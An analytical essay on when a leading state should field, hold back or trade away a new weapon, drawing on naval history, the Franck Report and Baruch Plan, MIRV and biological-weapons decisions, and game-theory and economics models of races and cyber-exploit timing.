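A leader that plans to follow has to notice in time that a rival has moved. Britain was lucky with *Gloire*, because a battleship takes years to build in a yard that visitors can enter. Even so, Britain did not decide quickly. Claremont reported accurately, but Walker, whose fleet stood to lose its value, at first explained the report away. A government that hopes a new weapon will fail is likely to ask for more proof than it needs.

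It also needs industry that can make the new weapon, which may differ from the industry that made the old one. In 1858 Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron as France, so it was well placed to build iron ships. It had no such reserve of capacity for building submarines. Its contract with Vickers gave the firm almost a monopoly, and by 1911 Vickers was badly behind on its orders. The Admiralty had to give two years' notice to end the arrangement. No other British firm had built a submarine, so the Admiralty turned to Italian and French designs to bring in other shipbuilders. A readiness gap can therefore last long after the first boats arrive.

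Britain could often safely adopt new weapons late because its main rival was weak. After a series of accidents, the navy went back in 1865 to guns loaded from the muzzle and kept them for about fifteen years. By the mid-1870s the French and German guns, which loaded from the rear, clearly had better range and armour penetration. Britain was also behind in steel, and in 1874 the navy's chief designer, Nathaniel Barnaby, visited a French steelworks and then ordered French steel for two British ships. These delays seem to have done Britain no harm. Breemer points out that, after Prussia defeated France in 1870, no responsible British leader still saw the French navy as a plausible enemy. But Fremantle, in his introduction to Fyfe, wrote that to "watch and wait" sounded plausible but was dangerous, and that the navy had too often resisted new inventions until it was well behind, as it had with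 ironclads and the new guns.

Outbuilding a rival also works best for weapons that fight their own kind. A larger fleet of ironclads could defeat a smaller one, so Britain could cancel the French lead by building more. Fremantle pointed out that British submarines, however many, would give little protection against a few well-handled French ones, as Goschen had told the Commons two years earlier. Britain could learn from its own submarines how such boats behaved and what they could not do. Fremantle expected trials to remove much of the "terror and mystery" around them, but admitted it was hard to see where a defence would come from.

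## The case for trading the lead for limits

A leading state gains little by outbuilding its rivals in a weapon if a larger stockpile can't protect it from a smaller one. More submarines could not have protected Britain from a few French ones, and more atomic bombs cannot protect a country's cities from an enemy with a few dozen. The leader may do better to persuade its rivals to go without the weapon, and it can offer to give up its own in return while nobody else has one yet.

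The leader's offer of a ban is worth most at the start. Suppose a rival is four years from having the weapon. If the leader agrees to a ban now, it gives up four years of sole possession, and the rival avoids four years of facing a threat it cannot answer. Three years later, the same ban would cover only one such year. Once the rival has a working weapon, it also has designers, manufacturers and generals who want to keep it.

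But the rival can also see that a ban would leave it without the weapon or the experience of making one, while the leader would keep its experience and could rebuild quickly if the agreement failed. The rival may therefore prefer to catch up first and negotiate afterwards. The leader is also rarely willing to give up a weapon that no one else has. American governments faced this problem with the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and with missiles and germ weapons around 1970.

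### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 the main work on the atomic bomb had moved from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and some of its scientists had time to think about what would happen after the war. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Germany in 1933. They finished their report on 11 June, eight weeks before Hiroshima.

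*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) forecast that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. It argued that secrecy could not extend the lead by much, because British scientists knew almost everything the Americans did and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. It also argued that a monopoly of uranium would not work, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some. The forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later, in August 1949.

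They also expected the United States to be worse off once others had the bomb. American industry and people were crowded into a few big cities, and an enemy could easily pick a hundred five-square-mile blocks whose destruction would cripple the country. A larger American stockpile would not help, because a frightened enemy would be tempted to strike first. The only other protection they knew of was to scatter the cities and factories across the countryside, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult, though easier for a government with unlimited power over its people.

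Franck and colleagues therefore wanted the government to use the bomb's first appearance to open negotiations. If the United States destroyed a Japanese city without warning, it would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted a ban. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The Americans could then say that they had the weapon, had not used it, and would renounce it if others accepted supervision. The committee did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

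If no agreement was likely, however, the Franck Report advised against even a demonstration, because it would start the arms race. The United States was about to learn how to make explosive from common uranium and thorium, which would give it a large stockpile in five or six years. The report advised waiting until then and letting others enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". But waiting might be worse if Congress would not pay for the work without seeing a bomb explode, since leaks could prompt rivals to start while the American programme stalled.

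According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), the committee did not persuade Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, or his advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee also could not have known that Soviet spies inside the project had given Stalin much more than guesswork, which weakened its advice to wait. Keeping the bomb secret would have gained less time than the committee expected, though perhaps some, since a government may spend more on a bomb it has seen destroy a city than on one it has read about.

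The case for a demonstration rested on the belief that every country would dread nuclear war, so only mistrust could prevent an agreement. Nobody can test this belief fairly, because the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki before it made an offer. The offer it later made suggests the belief was too hopeful.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the Truman administration asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, supplied most of the ideas. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body to own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the dangerous plants and license peaceful uses. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that they concentrated on ore because knowledge would spread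 anyway, but nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants also wanted the authority to do its own research, because inspectors who only inspected would fall behind and miss signs of cheating.

The consultants left out penalties because they might have implied distrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added them. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment and that no country should be able to veto it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States promised to eliminate its entire stockpile, but only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

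Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: all countries would first ban the bomb and then discuss how to check compliance. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that neither side changed its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

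Each plan's order of steps would have left one side exposed while the agreement took effect. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and hand over its mines while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. American officials saw the bomb as their main protection in Europe, where Soviet troops remained while the American army was going home.

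Critics often blame the plan's failure on Baruch's clause limiting the veto. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, so the veto was its main safeguard. Summerscales reports that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the consultants' version and rejected Baruch's at once. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought the Americans should have gone directly to the Soviet leaders.

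A softer plan would probably have failed as well. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government wanted to follow its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. This was only one conversation, but it fits the Soviet crash programme then under way and the Soviet refusal to admit foreign inspectors for decades afterwards. Even Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the plan's failure. The United States got nothing for its lead because Stalin expected to end it himself within a few years.

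### Missiles with several warheads

A MIRV is a missile carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. In 1961–62 American planners found they had more targets than missiles, and splitting each missile's load was a cheap way to cover them. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced the technology in *Life* magazine in September 1967. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the United States deployed its first land-based MIRVs in 1970 and its first submarine-launched ones in 1971. The Soviet Union followed on land in 1974 or 1975, depending on the source, and at sea in 1978.

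The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in late 1969, at what looked like a good time for a trade. The United States had tested MIRVs but not deployed them, and the Soviet Union had not tested any. But each government made an offer that the other was sure to refuse. The American proposal banned deployment but let the United States keep producing and stockpiling missiles it had already tested. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment, which nobody could check, but allowed the tests that Soviet designers still needed. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in his memoir that a cynic might suspect the two sides of secretly cooperating, a passage Michael Krepon quotes in *Why MIRV?*.

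The White House also made the offer conditional on inspections of Soviet air-defence sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, believed that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had chosen terms he knew Moscow would reject. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) supports this view by quoting Kissinger's memoirs, where he wrote that the offer would give the administration the "positive public posture" of having favoured broad limits.

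Nixon and Kissinger had reasons for wanting to keep MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was unlikely to pay for as many American ones. Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, later called MIRVs the only feasible response. They were also a hedge against Soviet missile defences, since many warheads can overwhelm a defence that would stop one. But a 1972 treaty severely limited those defences, yet the United States kept its MIRVs. In March 1974 James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the United States did not need MIRVs if the Soviets had no defences.

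Some officials even cited bargaining as a reason to build weapons. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told Congress in 1969 that MIRVs could be negotiated over if the Soviets proved not to be defending their cities, and in 1970 that they would help the American position in the talks. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) calls this a "risible excuse", because neither government gave up such weapons until Reagan and Gorbachev did about fifteen years later. A leader that builds a weapon to trade it also gains designers and generals who make the trade hard, just as the rival's designers and generals do.

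Senator Henry Jackson warned in 1972 that Soviet missiles were bigger and more numerous, so the Soviet Union would gain more from MIRVs once it had them. The three new Soviet missile types carried four, six and eight warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By 1978–79 almost 500 Soviet missiles carried multiple warheads, more than 3,000 in total. The whole American land-based missile force carried about 2,200.

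On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he should have considered more carefully in 1969 and 1970 what "a MIRVed world" would be like. Yet in July 1970 he had sent Nixon a memo explaining that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets followed. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on regaining nuclear superiority and misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. This is hard to reconcile with American intelligence, which had predicted that the Soviets would have MIRVs in 1971, three years earlier than they did. If Nixon and Kissinger believed that forecast, they gave up the chance of a ban for a lead they expected to last about a year.

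### Whether the Soviet missiles were dangerous

The case against the American decision assumes that Soviet MIRVs did real harm. American officials feared that Soviet warheads would soon be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checked this fear against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who kept records of missile tests.

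Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads land. American analysts put this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet MIRVs, later revised to 400, and at 220 to 280 metres for the improved versions of the late 1970s. Kataev's papers list 650 to 700 metres for the first missiles and 350 to 430 for the improved ones. The Soviets flew some of their test missiles a shorter distance than they would fly in a real attack, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in war.

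Small differences in a missile's accuracy greatly change its chance of destroying a concrete silo. In 1981 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached this level in 1991. He also finds that Soviet planners mainly wanted missiles that could survive an American attack and strike back, which is why they spent heavily on stronger silos and mobile launchers.

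This evidence weakens Jackson's warning considerably. Even so, the spread of MIRVs was expensive for the United States, because its leaders acted on what they believed at the time. Fear of a Soviet first strike helped to justify the MX missile, the Trident II and eventually a missile defence programme. When a leading state estimates how it will stand once its rivals have a weapon, it should probably include what it will spend out of fear.

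It is less clear that the two sides could have agreed to ban MIRVs. Soviet design work on the largest of the new missiles began in 1969, before the Americans had deployed any MIRVs, and the Soviet military wanted more warheads for its own reasons. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, thought the failure to ban MIRVs had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a MIRV ban and a limit on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

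The physicist Herbert York went further, arguing in 1972 that American MIRVs would have appeared by about 1970 whatever officials decided, because several separate projects were leading to them. *The Origin of MIRV* gives a good counterexample. In their early Venus missions, Soviet engineers released a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft using technology much like that of a MIRV, but the Soviet Union had no MIRV for over a decade afterward. Someone also had to want the weapon, and a government can sometimes change what its armed services ask for.

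### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and he asked for nothing in return. The argument behind the decision owed much to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist.

In 1963 the government's new arms control agency hired Meselson for the summer to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, and seeing a building where the army made anthrax spores. When he asked why, his guide, a colonel, said biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop making them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so its interest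 was to "keep strategic weapons so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

In April 1969, Meselson told senators that an American germ weapons programme would add very little to American strength and would encourage weaker states to copy it (*Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*). He reasoned that germs take days to make people ill and do no damage to missiles, so a nuclear power attacked with them could still retaliate in full. Germs were therefore nearly useless against a nuclear power, but they had real attractions for a small or poor country without nuclear weapons.

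In an interview with John Rezek for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Meselson described two reasons for giving up germ weapons from the memorandum that went to Nixon. The United States had more reliable ways to meet its main military needs, and it could not credibly oppose the spread of germ weapons while making them. American scientists had already published the basic methods after the Second World War, so there was little secret knowledge to protect, and by stopping Nixon could only avoid setting an example for other countries.

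Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* gives a less flattering account of Nixon's decision. Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and the renunciation was partly meant to mislead other countries into thinking them useless. On this account, Nixon gave up a more powerful weapon than he let on. But he still had the nuclear arsenal, and he shared Meselson's aim of keeping cheap weapons out of other hands.

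Britain had already drafted a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme far larger than the one Nixon had closed, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

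The American reasons for giving up biological weapons had never depended on Soviet compliance, which answers the obvious objection that the Soviets cheated and only one side disarmed. Soviet anthrax could have killed enormous numbers of people in a war, but it could not have stopped American submarines from firing back, and an American stock of anthrax would not have changed that.

Meselson told Rezek that if the United States had continued its biological weapons program, no lasting norm against these weapons would have been possible and the threat would now be much greater. Nobody can check this. He also overstated the record by saying that no state without other strategic weapons had ever seen germs as a deterrent, since Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin in 1990. Still, very few states have done anything similar, although the methods have been public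 for decades.

### Why the cases came out differently

Nixon could do without inspectors because he was giving up biological weapons, which he hardly needed. Truman could not, because the United States relied on the bomb in Europe and one hidden Soviet stockpile would have reversed the balance. A leader's willingness to accept limits may therefore reflect the weapon's value more than the leader's farsightedness. The military services resist even small concessions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tried to keep toxins, poisons that living things make, by classing them as chemical weapons. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing against this, and Kissinger later told him that Nixon had cared only about the part on the president's credibility.

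A ban on MIRVs would have been easier to verify than the negotiators made it look. No government would rely on a new kind of warhead without flight-testing it, and the United States could watch Soviet missile tests from outside Soviet territory. A panel under John McCloy, a veteran adviser to presidents, told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor a ban on further flight tests without on-site inspection. Opponents answered that the Soviets might already have tested MIRVs in some of their tests with three unguided warheads. They had not, but the argument would have become stronger with each further test.

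Agreement on inspections can also depend on who is consulted. Chemical companies helped to design the inspections for the later treaty on chemical weapons, partly to improve their public image. The American drug makers' association opposed inspections for the biological weapons treaty, and the talks collapsed after the United States withdrew. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, later told Meselson that he would have welcomed inspection, because a drug factory holds few valuable secrets, and that the association had never asked him.

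The MIRV talks also show how early a lead loses its value in bargaining. In 1970 Kissinger teased Dobrynin that it was clever of Moscow to propose banning something that only the Americans had. By November 1974 he was asking for limits himself. The Soviet Union had deployed only about ten land-based missiles with MIRVs by then, but it had finished testing them and begun production. The best terms Kissinger could get allowed each side 1,320 missiles and other launchers with MIRVs.

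## What the answer depends on: a worked calculation

People who want to field a weapon, hold it back or trade it away are mostly arguing about the same few quantities. A simple calculation shows how much each one matters and what has to be true for each position to be right. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, because nobody can measure what a year of naval supremacy is worth.

### The calculation

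Let b be the leader's gain in each year that it alone has the weapon, L its lead in years, and A the acceleration, meaning how many years sooner the rival gets the weapon if the leader fields it. Once both sides have the weapon, the leader loses c a year. If the leader holds back and the rival fields the weapon first, the leader loses d a year for a readiness gap of g years. A year in which neither side has the weapon counts as zero. The sums run to some distant year H.

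A leader that fields the weapon now gains b a year for L years, then loses c a year until year H:

b × L − c × (H − L)

A leader that holds back gains and loses nothing until the rival fields the weapon in year L + A. It then loses d a year until it catches up, and c a year after that:

−d × g − c × (H − L − A − g)

Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves b × L − c × A + (d − c) × g, so fielding pays if

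b × L > c × A − (d − c) × g

The left side is the value of the lead. On the right, c × A is the harm from facing an armed rival for A extra years, and (d − c) × g is the harm the leader avoids by never facing the weapon without one of its own. H drops out because both choices end with both sides armed. If a weapon will spread anyway, the only harm that counts against fielding it is the harm during the extra years that fielding adds.

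Suppose that the leader gains as much from each year it alone has the weapon as it loses from each year after its rivals acquire the weapon (b = c = 1), and that its lead lasts four years.

| Case | A | g | d | Worth of the lead | Cost of fielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rival, leader ready to follow | 6 | 0 | any | 4 | 6 | Hold back |
| Rival close behind | 1 | 0 | any | 4 | 1 | Field |
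| Slow rival, leader not ready | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Field |

In the first case the rival has the weapon in year 4 if the leader fields it and in year 10 if not, so fielding gives the leader four good years followed by six bad ones. In the second case fielding adds only one bad year. The third case has the same slow rival as the first, but a leader that doesn't field the weapon needs two years to catch up and loses 3 in each of them. That is 4 more than it would lose in those years if both sides had the weapon, so the loss from fielding falls from 6 to 2.

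When b and c are equal and there is no readiness gap, the leader should field the weapon only if the lead is longer than the acceleration. With a lead of six years and an acceleration of four, fielding is worthwhile unless the harm from a year after spread is more than 1.5 times the benefit of a year of sole possession.

The formula doesn't work if the rival would never build the weapon unless the leading state fielded it first. In that case the leading state loses nothing by holding back, and fielding the weapon is worthwhile only if the benefit of the lead outweighs the harm of facing an armed rival in all the years that follow.

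An impatient government has more reason to field the weapon, because the gains come first. If it values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the four good years in the first case are worth about 3.4 and the six bad ones about 3.1, so the answer changes from holding back to fielding. Holding back is therefore better only if the government is patient and the rival is slow.

If c is negative, the leader is better off when both sides have the weapon than when neither does. Acceleration then benefits the leader, so it should field the weapon whatever the other numbers are. It might even want to help its rival build one. Weapons and equipment that mainly help defenders are the most likely to fit this case. Early-warning satellites are a plausible example, since a state that can see an attack coming has less reason to panic and strike first.

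The same sums can include a negotiated ban, which is worth zero every year if both sides keep it. Over twenty years in the first case, fielding comes to −12 and holding back to −10, so the leader should accept a ban and even make some concessions to get it. But if the rival gains exactly what the leader loses, the rival is 10 better off waiting for its own weapon and will refuse. A deal is possible only if the rival also loses something in a world with the weapon, such as the money it spends or the danger of a war that ruins both. The Franck Report assumed that every country would dread nuclear war enough to make a deal possible. If the rival accepts a ban and then cheats, the leader is roughly where holding back would have left it, perhaps with a longer readiness gap because its designers have moved on to other work.

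### When the rival has a choice

The calculations above assume that the rival will acquire the weapon on a set schedule, a little sooner if the leader fields it. But the rival government makes its own decision, and the simplest way to include this is a game in which each side has two options. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the leader's result and the second is the rival's.

A rival that builds regardless:

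| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Leader fields | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Leader holds back | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

A rival that builds only if the leader does:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Leader fields | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Leader holds back | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The tables differ in one number, the rival's result if it builds the weapon alone. In the first table it gains 3. In the second it loses 1, perhaps because developing a weapon from nothing costs more than the weapon is worth to it, or because it fears the leader's reaction. Suppose the rival sees the leader's choice before making its own. In the first table the rival builds either way, so the leader gets −1 by fielding the weapon and −3 by holding back, and should field it. In the second the rival builds only if the leader fields the weapon, so fielding still brings −1 but holding back brings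 0, and the leader should hold back. The leader's own results are the same in both tables, so it cannot find the answer by studying its own forces alone.

The second game also comes out differently if the rival cannot see the leader's choice. The leader does better by fielding the weapon whatever the rival does, because it gets −1 instead of −3 if the rival builds, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not. The rival can work this out, so it expects the leader to field the weapon and builds its own. Both end up armed, which is worse for the leader than if neither were. So restraint protects a leader only if the rival can see it and believes it will last. A secret prototype shortens the leader's readiness gap, but a rival that learns of it has good reason to doubt the leader's restraint.

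Rivals also respond to how far behind they think they are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has some research strength and decides how much to spend on safety, which slows it down. The winner deploys the technology and may cause a disaster that harms both. The states compete less if they learn that they are far apart in strength, but cut safety sharply to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, the race is safer when the states know each other's strength, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

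Fielding a weapon gives rivals this kind of information, so it may discourage a distant rival and spur on a close one. Governments can also race against a rival that is hardly competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Some economic models support the hope, which Fisher may have had for *Dreadnought*, that a rival will give up when it sees a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms working towards the same patent. A firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and both firms would lose money if neither quit. In this model, if one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once. The early firm will always be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable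 whatever its rival does, so the late firm knows that it would eventually have to quit and saves its money.

The result changes if the late firm can overtake the leader. In one version, the research has two stages, and the late firm can get lucky in the first stage and pull ahead. In another, each firm learns of the other's efforts only after a delay, so the late firm can catch up before the leader responds. In both versions, the firms may compete hard while they are close, and one drops out only when the gap is wide.

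A late starter in an arms race has both of these chances, since military research has many stages and states hide their work. Coming second is also worth more than in a patent race, where the winner's patent shuts the loser out. The German battleship *Nassau* was useful even though *Dreadnought* was completed almost three years earlier. A lead should therefore deter a rival state less than it deters a rival firm, and it will deter best when the weapon is so expensive that being second is hardly worth the money.

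### The same split in economics

Economists have long asked whether a firm that dominates its market has more reason to invent than a newcomer does. Two of their best-known results give opposite answers, for much the same reason that the two games do.

Kenneth Arrow, in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), compared what a cheaper production process is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor in a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 million dollars a year with the old process and would earn 12 million with the new one. The invention is worth only 2 million a year to the monopolist, because the new profits replace profits it already has. An inventor with no old profits to lose can gain more, up to the full 12 million if the new process is good enough to make the old one worthless. Economists call this the replacement effect. Earl St Vincent's complaint about torpedoes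 followed the same logic.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its own market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982, and Gilbert (2006) compares the two results in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Suppose that a newcomer will patent the new process unless the monopolist does so first. If the newcomer gets the patent, the two firms will compete, with the monopolist earning 4 million a year and the newcomer 5 million. The monopolist should then compare the 12 million it would earn with the patent to the 4 million it would earn without it, rather than to the 10 million it earns today. The patent is worth 8 million a year to the monopolist and 5 million to the newcomer, so the monopolist will outbid the newcomer. This result holds because two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist does.

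So the same invention is worth 2 million or 8 million a year to the same firm, depending on what would happen if the firm did nothing. Arrow's monopolist is like a leading state whose rival will not build the weapon on its own, while Gilbert and Newbery's is like a leading state whose rival is about to build it.

Gilbert says the second result requires that the firm that spends most is nearly certain to win, that the patent keeps everyone else out, and that there is no other way into the market. In practice, the outcome of research is uncertain. Gilbert describes a 1983 reply by Jennifer Reinganum in which spending more raises a firm's chance of success but does not guarantee it. If the newcomer will probably fail, the monopolist again compares the invention with the profits it already has, and it spends less than the newcomer on inventions that make the old process obsolete. As a rough calculation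 with the figures above, if the newcomer has a chance q of succeeding, the invention is worth 2 + 6q million a year to the monopolist, which is more than the newcomer's 5 million only when q is more than a half.

Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that pre-emption disappears if firms can sell patents. A newcomer that is better at research can win the race and then sell the monopolist the patent, so the monopolist need not outspend it. States can seldom buy a rival's weapon in this way. Britain could offer to buy Fulton's system, but it could not have bought the French ironclad programme.

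Evidence from industry suggests that replacement can outweigh pre-emption even when rivals are a real threat. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of computer hard disks between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to innovate before newcomers did, and could do so much more cheaply, but they still innovated less. Igami estimates that their reluctance to compete with their own existing products explains at least 57 per cent of the difference.

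A monopolist that wins the patent keeps its rival out and can expect to protect its profits for years, but a state that fields a weapon first usually gets only a lead before its rival has the weapon too. By going first, the state avoids the period when only the rival would have the weapon, which is worth (d − c) × g in the formula. Gilbert and Newbery's argument therefore supports fielding a weapon much less strongly than it supports taking out a patent, unless the leader would need a long time to catch up.

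### When using a weapon may destroy it

The leader in these examples still has its weapon after revealing it, but some capabilities stop working once they are used. An exploit works only until the owner of the target system repairs the flaw, and the owner often discovers the flaw because someone exploited it. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), treat the decision to use such an asset as a choice about how high the stakes must be before using it.

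In their model, stealth, S, is the chance that the asset will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and persistence, P, is the chance that it will if the owner does not. Each year the owner sees the current stakes, s, and knows how likely different stakes are in future years, but not when they will occur. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the asset whenever the stakes reach it. G(T) is the average gain on those occasions. The discount factor, w, is the value today of a dollar received next year.

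The value of the asset, V, has two parts. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects the gain and keeps an asset that survives with probability S. In any other year, it collects nothing and keeps an asset that survives with probability P. With Pr standing for the chance that s is at least T, this gives

V = Pr × (G(T) + w × S × V) + (1 − Pr) × w × P × V

V appears on both sides because an asset that survives is worth next year what it is worth now. Solving for it gives

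V = Pr × G(T) ÷ [(1 − w × P) + Pr × w × (P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Let P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9, so that using the asset halves its chance of surviving the year. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses it on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the value is 5.77. No other threshold does better, though a threshold of 2 is almost as good.

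The die example leaves out what others learn from seeing the asset used. Suppose others copy the exploit after each use, and the resulting loss to the owner reduces G(T) by 2.

| Lowest roll on which to use it | Average roll when used | Value with no copying | Value if copying costs 2 per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 4.5 | **5.77** | 3.21 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.43 | **3.26** |
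| 5 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.94 | 1.96 |

The best threshold rises from 3 to 4, and the asset loses more than 40% of its value. If each use lost 4 to copying, the owner should wait for a 5 or a 6, and the asset would be worth only 1.25. An owner that ignores copying will use its exploits too often and pay too much for them.

Low stealth and high persistence both favor waiting, because the owner loses much by using the asset and little by keeping it. Rare but very large stakes also favor waiting. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy is to wait for one of the top three, even if copying causes no loss. But an owner whose asset will soon stop working anyway should use it at once. Axelrod and Iliev think this explains the early use of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

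Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's decision to stop exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and production elsewhere. China's hold on the market had lasted for years and would probably have lasted for many more, so they think it should have waited for a more serious dispute.

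The model requires estimates of S and P, but the evidence for them is thin. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which attacks using zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, lasted 312 days on average. They also report that over three years other people independently found only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws discovered in two web browsers, which suggests a persistence close to 1. They admit that the gains are the hardest to estimate and should account for the harm from breaking a precedent, which Stuxnet's owners may have underestimated.

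Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, think the model leaves out too much of this harm and so encourages governments to use cyber weapons early and often. They cite the damage to American relations with Germany after Berlin discovered the tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Their own model adds a loss for every year after the target discovers the attack. They prove that if gains and losses are steady or shrink over time, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never, because waiting only shrinks a net gain or postpones a net loss. If the possible gains rise and fall unpredictably, waiting can be better.

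The two models disagree less than this suggests. Axelrod and Iliev also find that an owner whose stakes never change should use its asset as soon as it can and for as long as it can. They recommend patience because they assume that quarrels between states vary greatly in importance, which seems more realistic. Paulson and Griffin are right that the losses need a separate term.

### What a lead is worth

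A weapon that can beat almost anything may still bring its owner only a modest advantage. In *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, Lohn (2026) gives one player in the children's game a fourth move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper and loses only to scissors. That player's chance of winning rises only from 50 to about 55.5 per cent.

The opponent adapts by playing scissors more often, four times in nine instead of three in nine. The owner then gains by playing rock more often, and plays dynamite no more often than it used to play paper. Most of the new move's value comes from what the opponent does to avoid it. If both players have dynamite, the game is even again. In larger versions of the game, a move that beats fewer others can be worth more than one that beats many, if it beats the right ones.

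Lohn's players start as equals, and the opponent always has a counter. If dynamite beat everything, its owner would win every round until the other side had it too. A leader should therefore ask how its rivals will avoid fighting on terms that suit the weapon. France, for example, responded to Fulton's torpedoes with small guard boats and a second anchor.

A lead is worth far more to a government that will fight a war to exploit it, as Fisher wanted to do. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model two states that bargain over something both want, though either can go to war instead. One has a new weapon, and the other has some chance each year of acquiring it. The state without the weapon can make concessions now, but it cannot credibly promise to concede as much once it has the weapon. The state with the weapon may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

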